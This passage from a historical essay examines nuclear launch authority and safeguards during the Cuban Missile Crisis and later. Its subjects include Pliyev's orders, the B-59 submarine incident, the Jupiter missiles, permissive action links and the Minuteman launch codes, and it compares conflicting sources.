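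The clearest document is Malinovsky's answer, the *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), which used the two men's code names. He told Pliyev, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow. The ban named the cruise missiles, the Lunas and the aircraft, and Pliyev had to confirm that he had received it. It made no exception for a loss of contact, the case the September draft was meant to cover. From then on, Pliyev had no authority to use any nuclear weapon on his own. The telegram cannot show what Malinovsky had told him months earlier or what Pliyev would have done under bombardment.

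The destruction of the American U-2 the same day probably did not prompt the ban, though Savranskaya suggests it may have. Malinovsky's telegram is timed 16.30. If that is Moscow time, it was still morning in Cuba, and the plane was not shot down until around midday. The heading also marks the telegram as a reply to a numbered message, which Kramer takes to be Pliyev's request.

### Did Pliyev ever have permission?

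Kramer concludes that Pliyev had no authority to use nuclear weapons at any time in the crisis and that the safeguards worked. Pliyev asked Moscow for permission, Moscow refused, and the warheads stayed in storage. His request is good evidence for this view, because a commander who believed he could already order a launch would have had less reason to ask.

The National Security Archive reads the same exchange as indirect support for Gribkov, arguing that Moscow would not have sent such a firm ban unless its leaders feared that someone in Cuba might fire without an order. But Pliyev's request explains the ban even if no earlier permission had been given, because Malinovsky could have been refusing something new.

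Gribkov's record as a witness is mixed. Archives confirmed his disclosure that the weapons existed. His 1994 claim that Pliyev had ordered warheads out of storage on 26 October without asking Moscow is disputed. Beloborodov denied that anyone had moved a warhead during the crisis, and Pliyev's deputy Leonid Garbuz supported him. In an interview with Kramer later in 1994, Gribkov admitted that he could not be certain. Beloborodov had reasons to describe his storage sites as secure, but he was in a better position than Gribkov to know whether warheads had left them.

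Malinovsky could still have given Pliyev conditional permission orally and withdrawn it on 22 October. Pliyev's request four days later would then have been an attempt to regain it. The text of that request might settle the matter by showing whether he was asking for permission he had previously held.

The disagreement over Pliyev's formal authority matters less than it first appears for judging what would have happened in an invasion. The National Security Archive accepts that the September order was unsigned, but its editors conclude that Soviet troops would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons against a landing from the start, because they had the means and expected to use them. Kramer puts more trust in the orders. He is right that they held, but no invasion tested them. He also found it sobering that Pliyev had asked for looser rules after Moscow had told him to leave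 the warheads out of his defence.

### Who ordered the attack on the U-2

On 27 October, Grechko decided to shoot down the U-2 without Pliyev's permission, which shows how the headquarters treated another restriction under pressure. According to Glaeser, Soviet air-defence troops had learned in training that bombers usually follow a reconnaissance aircraft, so the flight looked to them like the beginning of an attack. McNamara, relying partly on Gribkov, wrote that the Cubans had also urged the Soviet troops to shoot.

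Kennedy had already said that if a U-2 was shot down, he would attack the missile site responsible and possibly others. According to Glaeser, who uses Ernest May and Philip Zelikow's edition of the White House recordings along with later histories, many of Kennedy's advisers thought the shootdown meant Khrushchev was no longer willing to negotiate. Military advisers especially wanted to bomb at least the site responsible, but Kennedy decided against it.

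Morgan notes that nobody in the room could explain why the Soviet Union would shoot down an American plane just as it was offering a deal. The two acts were contradictory only if the same person had ordered both, as Kennedy's advisers assumed. If Kennedy had kept to his earlier decision to retaliate, he would have killed Soviet soldiers in response to an escalation that their government had not ordered.

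Khrushchev misjudged the attack too. Kramer found that Khrushchev and most others in Moscow thought Castro had ordered the Soviet troops to fire. Khrushchev had some reason to suspect him. In remarks printed in *Crisis Glasnost*, Castro recalled that the Cubans had been planning to open fire on American planes. The report Khrushchev received on 28 October left out who had made the decision, so it did not rule out Castro's influence.

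That afternoon Malinovsky cabled Pliyev that he had been "too hasty" in shooting down the plane, although Pliyev had not given the order. Nobody was punished for the shootdown. In the same cable, Malinovsky told Pliyev to start dismantling the R-12 missiles. Two and a half hours later, Moscow sent another cable ordering him not to fire the anti-aircraft missiles and to ground the Soviet fighters so that they would not clash with American reconnaissance planes.

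Glaeser argues that each leader was losing control of his own forces while believing that the other still had full control of his. The U-2 episode fits this argument well, but it is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons. To shoot down the plane, Grechko needed only an anti-aircraft crew that was ready to fire. To use a cruise missile against orders, he would also have needed Beloborodov's men to release a warhead and the missile troops to mount it.

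### Would an invasion have meant nuclear war?

Gribkov mentioned the tactical weapons as a matter of course during a presentation at the 1992 conference. Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive recalls in the Cold War International History Project's bulletin that McNamara interrupted the translator to make sure he had heard correctly. McNamara then asked Castro whether he had known about the warheads, whether he would have recommended using them, and what would have happened to Cuba. Castro replied that he would have agreed to their use and had expected his country to disappear.

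The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Pliyev alone would have decided whether to use the weapons. Specialists in Soviet command and control did not believe Gribkov at first. Later documents showed that the deployment plans included more tactical weapons than he had described, but did not confirm that Pliyev had permission to fire them.

By 2002 McNamara was convinced that an American invasion force "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire". The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* says an invasion would most likely have led to Soviet nuclear strikes on Guantánamo and the landing beaches. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* argues that even an air strike would probably have led to a nuclear attack on Guantánamo, because the commanders needed neither permission nor codes from Moscow. That reasoning confuses the ability to fire with the authority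 to do so. No lock would have stopped the commanders, but after 27 October they needed Moscow's permission.

For American troops to come under nuclear attack, some warheads would have had to survive about a week of bombing. Some probably would have, because the Americans did not know where the bunkers were. Soviet troops would then have had to get the warheads to the launchers. Beloborodov later described unexpected trouble transporting them even without air attacks, and bombed roads would have made it harder. His men would also have had to release the warheads, either on a proper order or by deciding to ignore the rules.

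Such an order could have come from Khrushchev. Castro had urged a Soviet nuclear strike if the Americans invaded, and Kramer infers from Khrushchev's reply that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons whatever happened to Cuba. But on 22 October Khrushchev had been willing to consider using tactical nuclear weapons against a landing. He might have changed his mind again if the Americans had begun killing large numbers of the almost 43,000 Soviet troops on the island.

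To fire nuclear weapons without an order, Soviet officers would have had to break a ban that was only days old. Bombing might have cut their link to Moscow and forced them to choose between accepting defeat and disobeying the ban. The U-2 attack shows that some officers at headquarters were capable of disobeying, and Pliyev's request shows that he was considering nuclear weapons as a defence against a landing. These are strong reasons to think the danger was serious, but they do not justify McNamara's "almost surely", which would be easier to defend if Pliyev had still had permission to fire when contact failed.

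Kennedy might not have invaded, either. The recordings show that he was reluctant on 27 October, the day the Joint Chiefs recommended an invasion. "We can't very well invade Cuba, with all its toil and blood," he said, when trading away the American missiles in Turkey could have removed the Soviet ones. But he had not ruled out an invasion, and neither he nor his advisers knew about the tactical nuclear weapons, which were the strongest reason against it.

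McNamara had better grounds for his view of what would have followed a Soviet nuclear strike. In his speech of 22 October, Kennedy had promised to treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and to retaliate fully against the Soviet Union. He made no exception for a missile fired by a local commander without orders. His words did not clearly cover a short-range rocket fired at American soldiers on a Cuban beach, but McNamara thought the United States would have had to respond with nuclear weapons in that case too. Glaeser thinks Cuba would have been the first target and sees some chance that Khrushchev would have accepted its loss to save the Soviet Union.

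### Castro's wish to keep the weapons

On 28 October Khrushchev promised to withdraw the weapons that Kennedy called offensive. Neither leader had mentioned the tactical nuclear weapons, because Kennedy did not know about them and Khrushchev did not want to tell him. Around 5 November Malinovsky instructed Pliyev to keep these warheads in Cuba under his own command, since nobody had discussed their withdrawal.

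Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy prime minister, had arrived in Havana a few days earlier to calm Castro, whom Khrushchev had not consulted about the agreement with Kennedy. Mikoyan assured the Cubans that they would keep everything except the offensive weapons. On 8 November he proposed gradually handing the remaining arms over to Cuban troops, whom Soviet specialists would train to operate them. Moscow agreed the next day.

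It is not clear whether the planned transfer included nuclear warheads. According to Norris, the Soviet Union planned to transfer the launchers first and the warheads later, which would have made Cuba the first nuclear power in Latin America. But Savranskaya notes that Mikoyan's proposal did not mention the tactical nuclear weapons, and in another cable from early November Malinovsky expected the Lunas and cruise missiles to stay "with conventional loads". On 13 November, however, Mikoyan promised Castro the most advanced weapons that Pliyev had and added that inspectors would find it practically impossible to discover the warheads, so Castro had good reason to think the transfer would include them.

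By then Khrushchev had also agreed to American demands to remove the IL-28 bombers, and Castro was so angry that he refused to see Mikoyan for several days. On 15 November, without consulting the Soviet Union, Castro ordered his troops to fire at low-flying American aircraft. Khrushchev sent Mikoyan a long and furious message the next day, complaining that Cuba wanted to drag the Soviet Union into a war "by a leash". Soon afterwards the Cuban foreign ministry told its representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. If the representative had repeated this in New York, the Americans would have learned about the weapons.

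Mikoyan now advised Moscow to take all the warheads home, and the Presidium approved. In its instructions of 22 November, it insisted that the weapons had always belonged to the Soviet Union alone. It also informed Mikoyan that Moscow had already told the Americans, falsely, that all nuclear weapons had left Cuba.

Mikoyan gave Castro the news that evening, in a conversation that lasted more than four hours. Castro argued that the Americans did not know about the weapons, that his people could hide them in caves, and that Soviet officers could train Cubans to use them without keeping a base on the island. Mikoyan answered that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. He had probably made this law up.

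Savranskaya concludes that Khrushchev gave up the plan because he could not control Castro and came to see how easily an ally with nuclear weapons nearby could start a war by accident. The available Presidium notes do not cover this decision, so the evidence for his reasoning is incomplete, but the sequence of events supports her conclusion. Khrushchev had first seriously considered putting the Lunas and IL-28s in Cuba under Castro's command. After October he knew that Castro had urged a nuclear strike and was ready to shoot at American planes during negotiations. Kramer believes that the experience also hardened Moscow's refusal to share nuclear authority with its Eastern European allies.

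On 25 November Soviet troops began moving the warheads to the port of Mariel. The cargo ship *Arkhangelsk* left with all 98 of them on 1 December, and American intelligence did not know what it was carrying.

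## Submarines, aircraft and allied missiles in the same crisis

On land in Cuba, separate troops guarded the nuclear warheads, and Moscow could cable the general in command. But the four Soviet submarines heading for the island carried both nuclear torpedoes and the officers who might fire them, and they had trouble reaching Moscow by radio. The United States also had problems with fighter aircraft in Alaska and with the missiles it had placed in Turkey and Italy.

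### The submarines and the American signals

The four were diesel submarines of the type NATO called Foxtrot. They left the Kola Peninsula on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet navy wanted a base. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Drent (2003) compares the submariners' recollections with American ships' logs in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, and reports that a special officer travelled with each nuclear torpedo. Brent Stricker, a professor at the US Naval War College, adds that this officer slept beside the torpedo and was the only person with the keys needed to load it. A captain therefore needed at least one other man's help to fire it.

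The American navy knew that submarines were coming but not that they had nuclear weapons. On 23 October McNamara told the navy to signal any submarine it found to surface and identify itself. Under the procedure, which the National Security Archive (2012) published, American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", each about the size of a hand grenade, and the submarine was to surface heading east. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quote Robert Kennedy's note that the minutes when McNamara explained this were "the time of greatest worry to the President".

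The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it. Drent writes that the captain of the submarine B-59 did. The evidence that the Soviets broadcast the procedure comes from a book by Peter Huchthausen, an American veteran of the hunt who filled his story with imagined dialogue, so the commanders' denial seems more reliable. If the commanders were right, their crews could not recognize the explosions as a signal, although Washington believed the two sides had agreed on it.

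### What happened on B-59

On 27 October American aircraft, helicopters and destroyers closed in on B-59 southwest of Bermuda. The submarine's batteries were almost flat, the temperature inside was at least 45°C, carbon dioxide was building up, and men on duty were fainting. For about four hours the destroyers dropped charges close to the hull. B-59 surfaced at about nine in the evening, hours after Soviet troops in Cuba had shot down the U-2.

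Valentin Savitsky commanded the submarine B-59. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also aboard and held the same rank. Savitsky left no memoir, and accounts of what he did that day differ even on whether the submarine was submerged at the time.

*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, by the leader of the radio-intelligence team on board, places the crisis before the submarine surfaced. An explosion stronger than the others convinced the crew that they were finished. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to contact the General Staff, summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

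Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told a different story in a 2012 interview with the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, summarised by the National Security Archive (2022). In Ketov's version, Savitsky had already surfaced and was on the conning tower, where low-flying American aircraft and bright lights convinced him that he was under attack. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below at once because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

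Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997). He described an aircraft that switched on powerful searchlights and then opened fire. The lights blinded the men on the bridge, and Savitsky, the captain, "physically could not give any orders". When Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov added that a captain might instinctively have dived at the first shots, and that once he was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at the submarine or beside it. He did not mention an order to ready a nuclear torpedo or anything he had done himself.

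The National Security Archive treats Arkhipov's description of a hypothetical dive as a veiled confirmation of the story. That is plausible, because he was angry that the press had published it and wanted to protect the navy's reputation. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 also did not mention the incident. Taken literally, however, Arkhipov's words contradict Ketov's, since a captain who could not give any orders could not have ordered a dive.

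Orlov was on board but did not see what happened on the conning tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Two other officers on B-59, including Anatoly Leonenko, who was in charge of its torpedoes, later supported the claim that Savitsky had ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. They were not on the tower either, and it is unclear how they would have known of an order that, according to Ketov, never went below. Savitsky may have lost his temper twice, once under water and once on the surface, but none of these men describes both occasions. Together, the accounts make it likely that Savitsky spoke of using the nuclear torpedo and that Arkhipov helped to calm him, but they don't show that anyone prepared the torpedo or aimed it at a ship.

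Orlov, Ketov and Arkhipov do not describe a vote on whether to fire. In the popular version of the story, the captain, Savitsky, and the political officer, Maslennikov, voted to fire, Arkhipov voted against, and the rules required all three to agree. Orlov does not report what Maslennikov advised, and Maslennikov plays no part in Ketov's account. The idea of a shared decision has some basis, because Savranskaya has said that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order, but the veterans do not mention such a rule when they describe their orders. Orlov also credits Savitsky with changing his own mind, which the popular version leaves out.

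### What the captains' orders allowed

Ketov recalled that Vice-Admiral Rassokha gave the commanders oral instructions for using the nuclear torpedo. They could fire it if an attack under water or gunfire on the surface holed the hull, or if Moscow gave the order. In the passage Stricker quotes, Rassokha then advised them to use the nuclear weapons first and "figure out what to do after that".

The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed 17 veteran submariners, reported a much stricter rule. The naval staff could authorise conventional torpedoes, but the nuclear torpedo needed a special order from the defence minister. Huchthausen's book contains both versions. In it, commanders hear the loose rules before sailing, and one later opens written orders that match Mozgovoi's account.

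Other evidence favours the strict version. Burr and Blanton describe an incident on B-130, another of the four submarines. Its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, wanted to impress the political officer and ordered his torpedoes prepared. The special officer warned him that he could not arm the nuclear torpedo without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did".

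Aleksei Dubivko of B-36 wrote that he could receive a signal to use his weapons only during scheduled radio sessions. He had to come close to the surface six times a day to listen, often in daylight with aircraft searching for him. He evidently expected the decision to come from Moscow, though he may also have had permission to act alone if his submarine's hull was breached.

The written orders for the operation are still secret, so both versions rest mainly on memory. The captains may have received a strict rule on paper and a looser one in conversation. Some veterans said the same had happened with Pliyev's orders in Cuba. Burr and Blanton also describe a fifth submarine, B-75, which carried two nuclear torpedoes. Its instructions to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if the Americans attacked them would have been broader than the permission Ketov remembered.

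On 27 October, however, Savitsky could not have lawfully fired the nuclear torpedo under either version, because Moscow had sent no order and the Americans had not holed his hull. But Arkhipov quoted an instruction that allowed a captain to use conventional torpedoes against an armed attack without asking anyone. That decision depended on whether Savitsky thought the aircraft was attacking him. If he had sunk a destroyer that evening, he could have claimed to be following orders.

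| | Nuclear torpedo on B-59 |
|---|---|
| Custody | The crew, with a special officer guarding the torpedo |
| Capability | The captain, the special officer and the torpedo crew, acting together |
| Authority | The defence minister, or in Ketov's version also a captain whose hull was holed |
| What the other side believed | That the submarine had no nuclear weapons and would understand the signals |

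### The stray U-2 and the Alaskan fighters

Also on 27 October, an American U-2 flew into Soviet airspace by mistake. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had left Alaska for the North Pole to collect air samples that might contain traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he ended up over the Chukotka peninsula in the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters left Alaska to find him and escort him home.

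The political scientist Scott Sagan reported in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the F-102s were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. The air force had loaded these in place of conventional ones when American forces went on a higher alert earlier that week. Each fighter carried only a pilot, and Sagan concluded that little except the pilot's discipline kept him from firing. The officials in Washington who learned that the U-2 was lost do not seem to have known that the fighters sent to help it had nuclear missiles.

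The pilots had no authority to start a nuclear battle themselves, because Eisenhower had given advance permission for air defence to senior commanders. If a Soviet fighter had chased Maultsby's U-2 to the Alaskan coast, a pilot might have mistaken it for the start of an attack on the United States, and would have had perhaps seconds to tell the difference. But the two groups of fighters never met, and Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided to a landing in Alaska.

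Khrushchev complained about the flight in his letter to Kennedy the next day. He suggested that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, which might have pushed it to "a fateful step". He did not know whether the flight was a provocation. Kennedy had not ordered the plane into Soviet airspace. When he heard about Maultsby, he reportedly remarked that there was always somebody who didn't get the word.

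| | Nuclear missiles on the Alaskan fighters |
|---|---|
| Custody | The fighter squadron |
| Capability | Each pilot alone, once in the air |
| Authority | The president, and senior air-defence commanders in an attack |
| What the other side believed | Khrushchev feared that the U-2 could pass for a bomber, and he probably did not know how the fighters were armed |

### The Jupiter missiles

The United States had 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. American officers kept control of the warheads, and a launch needed two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by a host-country officer. Kennedy worried that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union would strike some of these missiles in response, and that the crews of the others would then fire.

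The White House recordings of 22 October 1962 include President Kennedy's attempt to prevent an unauthorized launch of the nuclear missiles based in allied countries. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told him that the Joint Chiefs did not want to send a new order because the existing ones already forbade a launch without the president's approval. They thought repeating the rule would weaken their standing instructions. Nitze also explained that NATO's plans called for nuclear war if the Soviet Union attacked the alliance with nuclear weapons.

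Kennedy replied that the men in Turkey and Italy did not know, as he did, that the Soviet Union might make a limited reprisal for something that happened in Cuba. Those men might conclude that the United States itself was under attack. "I don't think we ought to accept the Chiefs' word on that one," he told Nitze. The Joint Chiefs then ordered that nobody fire the Jupiters without the president's specific authorisation, even if the sites came under attack. If anyone tried to fire them without it, the American custodians were to destroy the weapons or make them unusable.

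Kennedy accepted that the rule existed but doubted that frightened men with incomplete information would follow it. He had some reason for doubt, because the American commander in Europe still had Eisenhower's advance authority. The new order told the custodians what to do in the situation that most worried Kennedy, but it still depended on them to recognise and stop an unauthorised launch attempt, possibly while their base was under fire. There is no evidence that any crew tried to launch a missile.

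The order could reassure Soviet leaders only if they knew of it, and no record suggests that Kennedy told Khrushchev. A Soviet general considering a strike on the Jupiters would still have had to guess whether the surviving crews would wait for orders from Washington.

| | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy |
|---|---|
| Custody | American officers kept the warheads |
| Capability | An American officer and a host-country officer, using their keys together |
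| Authority | The president, with the host country's agreement |
| What the other side believed | Moscow saw American missiles aimed at it and probably did not know of Kennedy's new order |

### How great was the danger?

The Russian naval historian Komarov (2022) makes the fullest argument that people have exaggerated the danger at sea. In *Podvodniki v Karibskom krizise* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis"), he argues that the captains had no right to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission, that they knew this, and that no captain is known to have broken the rule. He calls Arkhipov's veto a legend based on crew members' exaggerated memories, and thinks it spread after Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive told a 2002 conference in Havana that a man named Arkhipov had saved the world. Komarov points out that neither Arkhipov nor Shumkov ever confirmed the story.

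Komarov is right to distrust the details. Arkhipov remembered nine destroyers around B-59 when it surfaced, but Komarov's study of the American charts shows there were never that many nearby. Arkhipov also spoke of more than 300 cannon shells. Drent doubts this because the navy's Tracker aircraft, which Mozgovoi's sources blamed, had no machine guns. Gary Slaughter, then a junior officer on the destroyer *Cony*, offers a likely explanation in Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He remembers a patrol aircraft dropping small incendiary devices, which went off with loud bangs and blinding flashes, to light up the submarine for its cameras.

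If the Soviet officers mistook photographic flares for gunfire, the witnesses are less reliable but the danger they describe is more credible. According to Slaughter, Savitsky believed he was under attack and turned his forward torpedo tubes towards the *Cony*. The destroyer's captain told Slaughter to apologise by signal lamp, and Savitsky accepted the apology and turned away. Komarov dismisses the manoeuvre as nonsense because the submarine could also have fired from its stern tubes. But that shows only that Savitsky did not need to turn in order to fire. He may have turned for some other reason and alarmed the Americans by doing so.

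Komarov's argument about authority is also weaker than it looks, because Grechko had broken a similar rule in Cuba that same day. Arkhipov's silence is weak evidence that Savitsky never gave the order, since Arkhipov kept the incident secret for decades. Komarov learned from Savitsky's widow that the two men had disagreed about what happened. In 2002, Burr and Blanton reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, but Ketov, one of them, told Savranskaya ten years later that he had.

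Sceptics have a stronger argument in the other two cases. The Alaskan pilots never saw a Soviet fighter, and the Jupiter crews faced no attack. Nuclear use in either case would have required several events that did not happen. On B-59, only the steps between an angry order and a launch were missing, though these included getting the special officer's cooperation and loading and aiming the torpedo.

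Some safeguards worked. On B-130 the special officer reminded his captain of the rule, and the two-key system prevented Turkish and Italian crews from launching Jupiters alone. Others failed or were missing. The signalling procedure probably never reached the men it was meant to protect, and the higher alert put nuclear weapons on single-seat aircraft whose pilots had to restrain themselves.

Individual restraint mattered most on B-59, and more than one person showed it. Savitsky gave way, Arkhipov stayed calm, and the captain of the *Cony* apologised when he could have answered a threatening move with force. But Arkhipov was on that submarine only because the brigade's staff officers had spread themselves among the four. If Ketov is right, Savitsky also lost valuable seconds because a man with signalling equipment was standing in his way. Morgan notes that recent histories tend to describe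 the crisis as both a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe. The outcome on B-59 depended on both luck and restraint, because luck gave a sensible officer time to intervene.

Orlov thought an accident was a greater danger than an unauthorised launch, because exhausted men were handling failing machinery. Burr and Blanton cite the naval historian Joseph Bouchard in support of this view. American crews could misread events too. On 30 October, sonar operators on the destroyer *Blandy* mistook decoys released by B-130 for torpedoes, and their captain prepared to fire. He had the authority to fire in defence of his ship, but no attack was taking place. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that conditions at sea might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

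Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons if Savitsky had fired his nuclear torpedo. The American aircraft carriers carried nuclear depth charges. Kennedy's advisers had already mistaken Grechko's decision for Khrushchev's. If a nuclear weapon had exploded among American ships that same evening, they would have had even less reason to suspect that a submarine captain had acted alone, and Khrushchev might not have known enough to tell them.

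## Locks, central staffs and automatic retaliation, 1962–1991

Kennedy was worried about allied missile crews before the Cuban crisis. On 6 June 1962 he ordered coded locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops were to fire it. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which contains the order and the memorandum behind it, sets out five possible programmes. Even the quickest would not have locked the Jupiters until June 1963, so during the crisis in October 1962 Kennedy could only send the Jupiters' American custodians another instruction.

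### Locks for the weapons in Europe

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, began the memorandum with four possible purposes for a lock: stopping a deranged individual, meeting the legal requirement of American control, keeping troops from firing without permission in a crisis, and making a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already dealt at least partly with the deranged individual. No available lock could fully protect a stolen weapon, because a captor might bypass it unless the weapon destroyed itself first. But he was confident that locks would deter soldiers from firing without permission in a crisis. Four months later, Kennedy came to fear that soldiers in Turkey and Italy might do so.

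Kennedy chose the widest programme, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and to take until August 1964. It covered American weapons in mainland Europe, in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. In March 1963 the government gave the work the highest national priority, according to the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August officials put off a decision on long-range missiles on American soil until they had studied a feasibility report.

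| Weapon | Protection |
|---|---|
| Bombs and longer-range missiles for NATO | An electromechanical lock that needed a preset number |
| Bombs that were hard to convert | A combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, as a stopgap |
| Short-range missiles and 8-inch shells | Arming plugs in safes that could destroy them |
| Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon | None in the first programme |
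| Minuteman, the main land-based missile in the US | No code from outside the launch centre until 1977 |
| Submarine missiles | No coded control on the whole force until 1997 |

Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the numbers that opened the lock. If necessary, the government could even give them to the American officer guarding the weapon, and the unit would then be as ready to fire as it had been without a lock. He wanted to reassure people who feared that a lock might keep a weapon from working in wartime. But this flexibility also meant that front-line units could gain the ability to fire during a crisis with no visible change to the weapon. A Soviet officer who knew that NATO's bombs had locks would still have had to guess who held the numbers at any given time.

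### The zeros on the Minuteman panel

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a prominent critic of nuclear command, believed that McNamara had been wrong about the locks on his own missiles. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking McNamara what he had believed about the Minuteman locks in the 1960s. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command had set them all to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The launch checklist required crews to confirm that nobody had dialled in any other digit. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

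Ten years later, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about the story. The Pentagon replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, which means making it ready to accept a launch command (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

Blair (2015) answered with military documents. A technical manual from June 1973 lists 00000000 as the normal setting of the switches on the launch panel. Under the wartime checklist, a crew member turned a switch to "enable" without entering a code. A manual from March 1978 added a step for entering one. According to Strategic Air Command's official history of 1977, the command made this change because it had to take the code out of the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability".

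The official history is the best of this evidence because the command wrote it soon after the event for its own use. It confirms that until 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to enable their missiles. The evidence for the zeros is slightly weaker. The manual proves that the switches were set to zero in normal conditions, but the claim that they stayed there during a launch depends on the missing step in the checklist and on the memories of Blair and other crew members. The Pentagon's denial might be literally true if the Air Force did not regard the zeros as a code, but that would mean the crews needed no code to enable their missiles.

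Steven Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, raised a different objection in *The secret code is 00000000*, writing that Blair had confused permissive action links with "use control systems". A permissive action link keeps a warhead from arming, whereas the Minuteman panel controlled whether the missile would launch. The distinction may explain McNamara's mistake, since he could have approved one kind of device and remembered the other. It does not affect Blair's main point that a crew needed nothing from higher command except an order.

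Blair had pressed the Air Force for years to guard against terrorists who might seize a launch centre, but Strategic Air Command changed the panels to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. With only one person awake, it needed a technical barrier to replace the rule that two people must watch each other. The new codes came from higher military headquarters, not from the president. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), in 1993 the armed forces still had every code needed to order an all-out attack.

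### The hotline and an absent president

Locks could stop a subordinate from firing, but they did not help an opponent learn who had ordered a shot. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link that could carry a written message between the capitals in minutes, whereas some letters had taken hours during the Cuban crisis. With such a link, Kennedy could have asked at once whether Khrushchev had ordered the attack on the U-2.

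Khrushchev's answer might still have misled Kennedy. Khrushchev would have denied giving the order, but he thought Castro was responsible and did not know about Grechko. Kennedy would have had no way to check the denial. The hotline let leaders tell each other what they knew and intended, which was valuable when at least one side knew the facts. It could not reach a submarine captain who had lost radio contact, and it depended on somebody with authority being awake at each end.

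In October 1973 Kissinger, Schlesinger, the White House chief of staff Alexander Haig and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs raised the American alert to its highest level since the Cuban crisis without President Richard Nixon, who was apparently asleep. Officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union was about to send troops to help the Arab states in their war with Israel. According to Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence". Blair recalled sitting in a launch centre in Montana around midnight when the Pentagon ordered the crews to get ready to fire. He and his crewmate took the launch keys and authentication codes out of their safe and strapped themselves into their chairs.

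The alert is not in serious doubt, and Blair experienced it himself. He learned only later that Nixon had slept through the decision, but historians widely accept this. The claim about drink is the weakest part of his account, since he could not have observed it from a Montana bunker and offers no witness. The four men raised the readiness of the forces, but they did not order anyone to use a weapon or claim the president's authority to do so.

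Soviet leaders would naturally have taken a worldwide alert as Nixon's own signal, and it would have been hard for them to tell otherwise. Their forces were going on higher alert too. In Montana, meanwhile, Blair and his crewmate had their keys in hand and 50 missiles under their control, four years before the Air Force replaced the panels. The rule that a second crew had to agree protected the missiles better than the lock did.

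Schlesinger reportedly told officers to check with him or Kissinger before obeying a launch order from Nixon, but this story is harder to assess. Most accounts place it in August 1974, just before Nixon resigned. Blair places it before the October 1973 alert. If Blair is right, officers had already heard that they should not simply obey the president by the night Schlesinger helped to alert the forces without Nixon. The conflicting dates suggest that the story comes from memory rather than a written order. Schlesinger probably said something like this, but his exact words and the number of officers who heard them are uncertain.

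### Soviet warheads in allied countries

The Soviet Union never gave its allies any nuclear warheads. From 1958 it supplied several East European armies with aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it called these the Warsaw Pact's "joint nuclear forces". Kramer found in East European archives that Soviet troops kept all the warheads. If they had ever fitted warheads to allied missiles, the missiles would have come under direct Soviet command as well. Moscow's allies had no veto like the one NATO's two-key system gave host countries.

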